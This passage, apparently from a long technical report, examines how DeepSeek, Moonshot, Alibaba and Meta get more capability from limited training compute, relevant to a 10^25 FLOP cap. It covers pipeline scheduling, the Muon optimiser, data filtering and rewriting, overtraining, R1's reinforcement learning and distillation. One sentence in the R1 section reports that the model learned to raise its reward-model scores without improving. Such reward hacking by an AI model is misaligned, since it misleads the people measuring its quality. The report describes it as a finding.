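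(P/2 − 1)(T + B − 3W)

where *T* is the time for a forward and a backward pass done together. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of time, a backward pass takes two, half of which is for the stage's own parameters, and the two together take three. With 16 stages, the idle times are 45, 15 and 14 units. If the bubble were the only problem, DualPipe would hardly be worth the trouble over the earlier improvement.

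The larger gain comes from overlapping communication with computation. Because batches travel in both directions, a chip usually has a forward pass for one batch and an independent backward pass for another. DualPipe splits each pass into attention, sending tokens to their experts, the experts' computation, and collecting the results. While one batch's tokens are in transit, the chip computes for the other batch. Communication took about as long as computation in V3, so doing them in turn would have roughly doubled the length of the run. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the communication overlapped with computation.

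This uses more memory, because each chip handles two different stages, one for each direction, so DeepSeek has to store two copies of the parameters. Communication also occupies 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software, which sends a token over the slow link to each destination server only once and then forwards it over the faster links inside. With this software, V3 could have sent each token to 13 experts instead of eight with the same communication overhead. But the five extra experts would have added FLOP for every token, so a design that suits the network can be a poor choice under a FLOP cap.

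For V4, DeepSeek combined the experts' computation, communication and memory access in a single program on the chip, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The company also dropped V3's rule limiting each token to experts on at most four servers.

### The $5.6 million figure

V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

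| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure, like the chip-hours, leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the cost of training the reasoning model that V3 learned from in post-training. The hours are consistent with V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so the figure is credible as the cost of one training run. On the same basis, training Llama 3.1-405B cost about $62 million.

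In Interconnects, Lambert calls it deceptive to value a model at the market price of its final run. He estimates that the pretraining experiments for V3 used two to four times as much compute as DeepSeek reported for the run, which would add $11 million to $22 million at the same hourly price. He puts the cost of running the laboratory for a year at closer to $500 million, though he admits to knowing little about business costs in China. Buying 2,048 H100s at the $30,000 he assumes for each would have cost $61 million, eleven times the price of the final run.

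Lambert accepts the chip-hours as a measure of how efficiently DeepSeek trains, and he later added a note acknowledging that DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself. He objects to people comparing the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend in a year, which pay for staff, experiments and many models. The fair comparison is with the $62 million for Llama, a difference that reflects the same 11 to 1 ratio in operations.

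Most of the omitted experiments would not count toward a cap either, if the cap followed the European Commission's rules. Cheaper operations therefore help a capped developer indirectly. A laboratory that halves its cost per operation can afford twice as many experiments, some of which may show it how to use fewer operations in the final run.

### More from each operation

Multi-token prediction, in which an extra module predicts one token further ahead, is one attempt to learn more from the same text. V3's training tries to reduce the sum

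main loss + λ × loss of the extra prediction

DeepSeek set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. Its engineers suggest that the second prediction gives the model more to learn from each token and may lead it to prepare for later text. DeepSeek reports better benchmark results with the method and kept it unchanged for V4. The extra module adds nearly 4% to V4-Pro's pretraining compute, so under a compute cap it is worthwhile only if it saves more than that. After training, a developer can discard the module or use it to generate answers faster.

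V4 also has new connections between layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a token's running list of numbers. Hyper-connections keep several such lists, *X*, side by side:

next X = B X + C F(A X)

Here *A* is a set of weights that blends the lists into a single input for the layer *F*, *C* spreads the output back over the lists, and *B* mixes the lists with one another. The layer still processes one list of the usual length, so this adds few operations.

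The mixing happens again in every layer, so if *B* enlarged the numbers by 5% each time, they would be about 20 times as large after 61 layers. DeepSeek found that training with many such layers was often unstable. In V4, it requires every entry of *B* to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to one, so *B* averages the lists and can't amplify them. The software enforces this by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

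### Muon

V4's other change is its optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters using gradients from the backward pass. A parameter's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. For a decade the usual optimiser was Adam or its variant AdamW, which DeepSeek used for V3. AdamW treats each parameter separately, dividing a running average of its gradients by their typical size, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

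Muon takes a whole matrix of parameters at once. Suppose the averaged gradients for a tiny matrix are

| | |
|---|---|
| 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 4.95 | 5.05 |

This matrix multiplies the list (1, 1) by 10 and the list (1, −1) by only 0.1, so it has one strong direction and one weak one. If the gradients stay the same from step to step, AdamW turns all four entries into 1. The resulting correction doubles (1, 1) but turns (1, −1) into zero, so the weak direction is lost. Muon makes both directions equally strong. Its correction has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which leaves both lists unchanged. The idea is that rarer patterns in the text often show up in the weak directions, and Muon lets the model learn from them too.

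Calculating the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation. It first scales the matrix *X* so that no direction has a strength above 1, and then repeats the following step five times, where Xᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns exchanged:

X → 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 (X Xᵀ)² X

Each round changes a direction's strength from *s* to 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 both become about 0.7.

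For matrices and batches of V3's size, this adds well under 1% to the training compute. Muon also stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two. But each chip usually holds only part of a matrix, so the chips have to gather the whole matrix before they can correct it. Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI put the optimiser's time at 1% to 3% of the time taken by the forward and backward passes. To adapt Muon for large runs, they had to shrink the parameters slightly at each step to stop them growing too large, and scale the corrections so that matrices of different shapes changed at the same rate.

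### How much compute Muon saves

In the most favourable results, Muon saves about half the FLOP. Liu and colleagues trained dense models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with both Muon and AdamW. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the FLOP that AdamW used. They tuned the settings for AdamW and reused them for Muon, which if anything favoured AdamW. *Muon* (2025), a study of the optimiser in sparse models, gives a range of 48% to 52%.

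Other measurements are much lower. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW for the same loss. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers separately on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on their smallest models (0.1 billion parameters), but only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Wen and colleagues blame badly tuned baselines for many claims of a twofold gain. In one popular AdamW recipe, correcting only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

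The amount of training text may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained their five model sizes at close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues went up to eight times that ratio, where they found the 1.1-fold gain. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, so in this respect Wen and colleagues' test is closer to how developers train large models.

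Moonshot's own results also suggest that the saving shrinks with scale. In the fitted curves, loss falls slightly faster with compute for AdamW (exponent −0.054) than for Muon (−0.052). If the curves are extended from the largest of the five sizes to V3's compute, the FLOP Muon needs to match AdamW's loss rises from 52% of AdamW's to about 74%. This extrapolates across a factor of more than 9,000 in compute, and rounding in the exponents alone could put the figure anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

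The largest direct comparison of Muon and AdamW in these studies used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP per model. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens each, one with each optimiser. The Muon version scored 37.2 on a coding test, compared with 29.3 for the AdamW version, and 19.8 compared with 16.1 on competition mathematics. It was level on academic knowledge and two points behind on difficult reasoning. But they tested the models partway through a longer schedule, before the learning rate had come down, and Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimisers can change during that last phase.

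Using fewer FLOP doesn't always save time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which tested small language and image models, Muon did better in every comparison on equal data. But AdamW did better on language when they were compared by training time, because the standard Muon software took up more than half of it. That overhead is far smaller in a well-engineered large run.

It is also unclear whether Muon's advantage over AdamW lasts beyond pretraining. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, fine-tuned models of 30 to 600 million parameters and measured what they learned and what they forgot. The Muon models always had lower pretraining loss. But with enough pretraining text, the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning, and larger models needed less text for this to happen. On a mathematics dataset, the reversal came at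 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite in Moonlight, where the version trained with Muon throughout performed best after fine-tuning. Moonlight is much larger than anything Li and colleagues tested, but it is only one model, while Li and colleagues did nearly 600 pretraining runs. Several developers have chosen Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that use it, and notes that K2's loss never spiked during training on 15.5 trillion tokens.

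For a large run, Muon seems more likely to save 10% to 25% of the FLOP than half. It can't explain V3's lead over Llama 3.1-405B, since V3 used AdamW, but it could explain some of K2's lead over V3, because K2 used a variant of it. Muon and K2's greater sparsity together would be equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute, which seems too little to explain K2's 27-point lead on SWE-bench Verified.

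## Pretraining data: how many tokens and which

Kimi K2's extra experts and newer optimiser don't fully explain its lead over DeepSeek-V3. Better training text may account for some of the rest. A developer with a fixed number of FLOP must first decide how much text to train on, which also determines how large the model can be, and then choose which text to use.

### Splitting 10^25 FLOP

Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token by the usual rule, so a run of 10^25 FLOP can use any combination of active parameters and tokens whose product is about 1.7 × 10^24.

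| Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 128 | 9,900 |
| 37 | 45 | 1,200 |
| 49 | 34 | 690 |
| 100 | 17 | 170 |
| 200 | 8.3 | 42 |
| 290 | 5.8 | 20 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is very close to the third row, and the last row has the Chinchilla ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the Chinchilla result, finds a similar ratio of 25.6 in one of its analyses.

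Sparse models do best with more training tokens per active parameter than dense models. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a loss formula to more than 280 training runs. At 10^20 FLOP, the formula predicts that the best dense model uses 6 tokens per parameter and the best model with 32 experts uses 37 per active parameter. At 10^22 FLOP the figures are 5 and 11, so the difference shrinks with scale. Tian and colleagues' formulas, extrapolated from 3 × 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP, give about 170 billion active parameters and 9.6 trillion tokens for a model that uses 8% of its experts.

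Developers train models on much more text than is best for their compute, which is called overtraining. DeepSeek-V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter, Kimi K2 about 480, V4-Pro 670, Qwen3-235B 1,600 and V4-Flash 2,500.

### What overtraining costs and saves

A finished model uses about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model is cheaper to run for as long as anyone uses it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the least

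total compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

A developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens could instead train a 7-billion-parameter model on more text until it is equally good. This adds about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP to training and takes 2.4 × 10^22 off serving, for a net saving of 1.7 × 10^22, or 17% of the total.

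The same reasoning applies to V4-Pro, although the numbers are rougher. The loss formula that Sarkar and colleagues fitted to sparse models predicts that a model with 190 billion active parameters and 6 trillion training tokens would match one with 49 billion active parameters and 34 trillion tokens, if both activated the same share of their parameters. The larger model would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train instead of 10^25. But it would need four times as much compute for each token it served, so the training compute saved would be used up after about 11 trillion served tokens. It would also have more than 6 trillion parameters to store.

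A cap on training compute would change this calculation, because the extra training counts toward the cap and serving the model does not. A developer that had reached the cap and cared only about ability would train a larger model on less text. By the same formula, this would improve the model about as much as using 1.4 times the training compute. The true figure could be higher, because Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that loss kept falling, but more slowly than formulas fitted at ordinary ratios predict.

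Another reason to prefer a small model is that it can attempt a question more times with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, gave every model the same compute for answering, so a model a tenth of the size could make ten times as many attempts. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. By that measure, a model with a 20% chance per attempt would solve 89% of questions in ten attempts. In practice, the extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a test suite for code.

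On this measure, the best models were far smaller, and trained on more tokens, than the Chinchilla ratio implies. All the models Roberts and colleagues trained had fewer than a billion parameters, so their forecast for 10^25 FLOP is an extrapolation. They also found that overtrained models were harder to fine-tune but kept their advantage after fine-tuning.

### Choosing the text

Overtraining takes tens of trillions of tokens, and most of the web is poor text. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term to the Chinchilla formula and tested it by adding different amounts of noise to the training text. Loss changed predictably with quality, and cleaner text let a smaller model reach the same loss. However, added noise is easier to measure than the relative value of web pages.

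Developers filter pages with classifiers. A large model rates a sample of pages, for example from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small model trained on those ratings then rates the rest. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained identical 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, using about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP per model. Training on pages rated 0 or 1 gave an average score of 8.8 across 12 benchmarks, and training on pages rated 4 or 5 gave 11.8. DCLM, a web collection filtered differently by other researchers, gave 13.8, so the choice between two reasonable filters mattered about two-thirds as much as the choice between high- and low-rated pages.

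Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for Qwen3 by educational value, field, domain and safety, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It then used small test models to choose the training mixture document by document, whereas earlier methods mostly set the share of each whole source. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and template-based web pages from V4's training text to reduce the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that can occur when models learn from machine-written text.

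Code and mathematics are a large part of these corpora, but most developers don't disclose the exact shares. Meta's paper on Llama 3 is an exception, reporting a mix of about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. *DeepSeek-V4* describes mathematics and code as core components without giving percentages.

Many developers also save selected text for late in training. Alibaba first trained Qwen3 on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text, and finally on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. It also lowered the learning rate faster in the second stage, so the benefit of that stage can't be credited to the text alone. DeepSeek added records of agents performing tasks partway through V4's training to improve its coding. The *Arcee Trinity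 Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix divided into phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens sampled proportionally from that mix.

### Rewriting scarce text

Good text on a given subject is limited. Training on an encyclopedia once doesn't teach a model much of its content, but repeating it many times makes the model start to memorise the wording. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used a language model to rewrite the text in different styles and from different perspectives, so that K2 would be trained on the same facts in new words. The software splits a long document into pieces, rewrites each with the earlier ones as context, and joins them. It then checks that each rewritten passage still means the same as the original.

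Kimi Team tested this on an early version of K2, using text from Wikipedia and the SimpleQA test.

| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

The model saw roughly the same amount of text each time, so the gain of about five points came almost entirely from the rewriting. A single rewritten version produced most of the gain, which may be why Moonshot rewrote each of its large knowledge collections at most twice. For mathematics, Moonshot rewrote good documents in a style similar to a student's study notes and translated material from other languages into English.

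The experiment is clean but narrow, because it tests short facts, where rewritten encyclopedia text should help most. The result also doesn't give a compute multiplier. Moonshot lists factual errors and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems with using the method more widely.

### How Qwen and DeepSeek doubled their corpora

Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens covering 29 languages, and Qwen3 on 36 trillion covering 119. It used earlier Qwen models to produce much of the additional data. Qwen2.5-VL, which can read images, extracted text from many PDF-like documents, and Qwen2.5 cleaned it up, which added trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder generated trillions more as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code snippets.

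Alibaba reports that the pretrained dense model Qwen3-32B performs about as well as Qwen2.5-72B, which has a similar design and more than twice as many parameters. Qwen3-32B scores higher on MMLU-Pro (65.5 to 58.1) and lower on the older MMLU (83.6 to 86.1). It took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only 11% less than the 7.8 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen3's new training text may be better than this small saving suggests, because Qwen3-32B was trained on 1,125 tokens per parameter and Qwen2.5-72B on only 250. Overtraining a model this way uses compute less efficiently, and better text could have made up for some of that.

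DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, V4-Flash on 32 trillion and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. For the V4 models, it built on V3's text, adding a larger multilingual collection and many more long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2, an update of V3 with the same number of parameters as the original, but the pretrained V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. It scored lower on BigCodeBench, a programming test (56.8 to 63.9), and on competition mathematics (57.4 to 60.5). DeepSeek credits architecture, data and training methods together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

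### How much compute better text saves

Controlled studies can isolate the effect of the training data by keeping the model the same and changing only the data. The compute multiplier is then the ratio of the tokens needed to reach the same result.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, Meta, 2025) trained over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters. With a lot of training text, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no better than web text. The largest runs used 200 billion tokens, and the fitted curves extend to 8 trillion.

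*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the company's rewritten text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores of a same-sized model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. It needed 66.2 billion tokens to match Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's rewritten collection. DatologyAI started from web text it had already selected for quality, so the first result reflects both filtering and rewriting. The company also sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large gains.

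*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier work and estimates the gain from better data selection at 3x at most, but excludes this estimate from its totals as too uncertain.

| Source | Compared with | Measured by | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Unfiltered web text | Loss on held-out text | 5 to 10 |
| *BeyondWeb* | Lightly filtered web text | 14 benchmarks | 7.7 |
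| *BeyondWeb* | Nvidia's rewritten text | 14 benchmarks | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Earlier data selection | Survey of earlier work | up to 3 |

The multiplier depends mostly on the quality of the data used for comparison. No serious developer now trains on unfiltered web text, so the figures of 5 to 10 are a poor guide to an advantage over a rival. A factor of up to about 3 is more plausible against a developer that filters carefully but doesn't rewrite. Against the current leaders it is probably smaller still, since *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5, Grok, Kimi K2 and Qwen2.5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rewritten text.

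It would also be wrong to multiply this by the savings from sparsity and from Muon. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements separately in small models, and the individual gains multiplied to 21.7x. When they combined the same improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9x.

Rewriting doesn't seem to need a strong model. Kang and colleagues got no better results from a 70-billion-parameter rewriter than from an 8-billion-parameter one, and Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit above 1 billion parameters for most kinds of rewriting. Their best rewriter, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, followed instructions badly. Only 68% of its mathematics problems came with complete solutions, compared with 100% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. But the Qwen3 problems were much more alike, and a model trained on them did worse, so variety apparently mattered more than following the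 instructions exactly.

Today's training methods also leave a lot of information in the text unused. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models look up passages from pretraining collections while answering questions, in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. On MMLU, this helped about as much as using five times the pretraining compute. The lookup happens after training, so it wouldn't count toward the AI Act's threshold.

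### Contamination and training to the test

A sceptic could say that "better" text just resembles the tests, which can happen in two ways. In contamination, the training text contains test questions or close copies of them. In benchmark-targeting, the developer trains on material in the same form as the tests, which may raise scores by more than it improves the model.

The evidence for benchmark-targeting is fairly strong. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages as tables followed by a question and answer, the score on SQuAD, a reading test, was 18.7 points higher than with DCLM. The score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 9.3 to 7.7. They caution that data in the format of a benchmark is not the same as good data. This also makes *BeyondWeb*'s multipliers less convincing, because they were measured on benchmarks and the training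 text included questions and answers.

Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary held-out text from 15 sources, so format can't explain their result. Contamination can't easily explain K2's SimpleQA gain, because all three versions of the experiment used the same Wikipedia articles, and any answers in those articles were available in every version.

Niklaus and colleagues also searched their training text for test questions and found matches in 735 documents per billion tokens of rewritten text, compared with 841 in the original web pages. But such searches look for shared runs of words, so they might miss a rewritten question. Fang and colleagues found that the gains from looking up passages persisted after they removed contaminated text, which suggests that the collections contain much more than leaked answers.

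These studies are evidence that better training text produces real gains, but they used small models and mostly public data. They can't rule out contamination in Qwen3, K2 or V4, whose training text is private. V4-Pro's weaker results on held-out coding tasks are also inconclusive.

### What developers don't disclose

The descriptions of the training text for Qwen3, K2 and V4 give total token counts but not the share of each kind of text. Kimi Team names four domains (web text, code, mathematics and knowledge). Alibaba says its models wrote "trillions" of tokens, which could be a tenth of the corpus or a third. None of the three developers lists its sources or says how much of the total is repeated text, so 33 trillion tokens from one company may contain less distinct material than 20 trillion from another.

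Moonshot doesn't identify the model that rewrote K2's training text, and Alibaba doesn't give the sizes of the Qwen2.5 models that wrote text for Qwen3. Both omissions matter because the European Commission counts the compute used to write private training text. Writing 5 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP with a 72-billion-parameter model, but less than 2 × 10^22 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Neither amount would bring Qwen3-235B near 10^25 FLOP, but the larger one is more than twice the difference between 10^25 FLOP and the usual estimate for V4-Pro. DeepSeek gives no figure for how much of V4's training text a model wrote.

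## Post-training and learning from stronger models

Pretraining takes most of the FLOP in a large training run, but some of the biggest jumps in test scores come from post-training. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Training R1 from V3 took less than 6% of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3. Post-training is also the stage when developers can most easily train a model on a stronger model's outputs, so part of the apparent efficiency of models trained with under 10^25 FLOP may come from models trained with more.

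### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek took the pretrained version of V3, before any fine-tuning, and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers software can check. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. One rule compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the model's program on test cases. Another checks that the reasoning is in the required format, but nothing grades its content.

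The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the model's answers with one another. For each question the model writes 16 answers. If answer *i* earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the problems have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does.

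Each update then tries to increase the average, over all the answers, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising ρᵢ for good answers and lowering it for bad ones increases the total. The clip function holds ρᵢ within set limits so that a single batch can't change the model too much. The penalty Dᵢ measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and DeepSeek gave it a weight β of only 0.001. The older algorithm PPO also needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward partway through an answer. GRPO saves memory and compute by omitting this second model.

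DeepSeek calls the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens, although no rule rewarded length. The model also increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens late in the run, accuracy and length both jumped.

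R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. These steps mostly made the model easier to use. R1 scored 83.3 on following instructions, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero, but it scored lower on graduate science, at 71.5 compared with 75.8.

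| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The released V3 had already learned from an earlier reasoning model in the R1 series, so the pretrained model's 15.6% on AIME is a better starting point than the V3 column. The gains are largest in mathematics, where checking an answer is quick and reliable. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. For general helpfulness, it had to score responses with a trained reward model. It used these scores only for the last 400 steps, because with more training the model being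 trained learned to raise its scores without getting better.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 H800-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 an hour, that is $294,000. Like the $5.6 million figure for V3, this excludes earlier experiments. It also excludes the cost of training V3.

The share of FLOP was even smaller. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step, or 5.3 million in all. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them, running the earlier copy of the model over them and training on them would have taken 2 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of V3's pretraining. The share of chip-hours was larger because a model generates one token at a time, and chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

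Post-training's small share of R1's compute is a poor guide to newer models, because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, with more reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks. GLM-5's pretraining took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If GLM-5.3 also uses GLM-5's base model, Zhipu could have used another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, about as much as V3's pretraining, before reaching 10^25.

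### Compute spent on answering

Reasoning models use more compute to answer, which a cap on training compute doesn't count. R1 uses about 74 billion FLOP per token, excluding attention. A direct answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP, and one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 20 times as much. About 4.5 billion of the longer answers would take as much compute as V3's pretraining.

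Users can also raise accuracy by having a model answer a question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. When DeepSeek did this with 16 answers per AIME question, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. The nine-point gain took 16 times the compute, far more per point than the model's earlier gains from learning to reason at length.

For one hard problem, though, even a poor return on compute may be worthwhile, because answering takes so much less compute than training. The 190 million tokens that V4-Pro wrote in Artificial Analysis's tests took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or two millionths of its training compute. DeepSeek has also reduced the compute needed for long reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro uses 27% as much compute per token as V3.2 when the text is a million tokens long, although V4-Pro has more active parameters.

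Longer reasoning helps much less with facts the model never learned. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the pretrained V4-Flash answered 30.1% of questions correctly and the pretrained V4-Pro 55.2%. Even at its highest reasoning effort, Flash still trails Pro on knowledge. According to Huxiu, Moonshot's Kimi K3 team wrote that quick gains from inference compute had hidden a shortage of pretraining, and that this shortage became an important reason for the growing gap with the frontier. Moonshot went back to scaling up pretraining for K3.

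### Llama 3.3 70B

Post-training can partly make up for less training compute, without long reasoning or sparsity. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, in December 2024. It appears to be the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B with new post-training, since Meta reports 7 million H100-hours and the same pretraining data cutoff for both. The table shows Meta's reported figures.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
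|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| BFCL v2 (use of software tools) | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

Llama 3.3 70B was trained with about a sixth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet it scored higher on mathematics and instruction following and almost as high on code. It closed only part of the gap between Llama 3.1 70B and the 405B model on academic knowledge, or none of it, and did not improve on the earlier 70B model in tool use.

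The comparison favors the smaller model, because the 405B version still had its post-training from July 2024 and might also have gained from the newer methods. The larger model may also have helped train the smaller one. Meta reports in its Llama 3 paper that it used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. It also says that Llama 3.3's fine-tuning data included more than 25 million synthetic examples, but it doesn't name the model that generated them. If the 405B model generated some of them, part of Llama 3.3's strength comes from a model trained with nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

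### Forms of distillation

The simplest form of distillation is to train the student model on the teacher model's text. The developer collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest token by token. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's parameters, so this works with any model whose answers it can buy.

DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so at this size the model learned more from R1's reasoning than from its own attempts.

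A student can learn more from each token if it trains on the teacher's probabilities rather than only its text, because the probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible. But the developer needs the probability of every possible token, and the two models normally have to divide text into the same tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models typically return text and at most a few probabilities, so their rivals mostly have to train on the text alone.

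Both methods can leave the student unprepared for its own mistakes if it practises only on texts the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step. Training then reduces

D(student ‖ teacher) = Σ s(t) log( s(t) / p(t) )

where *s*(*t*) and *p*(*t*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *t*. Suppose the teacher gives 49.9% to each of two sensible next tokens and 0.2% to a bad one. A student that always picks the same sensible token gets a value of 0.70, and a student that spreads its probability equally over all three gets 1.44. The measure tolerates a student that learns only one good way to continue, but it punishes one that often writes something the teacher would avoid.

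### Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning in its Qwen3 report. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on text generated by a teacher model.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
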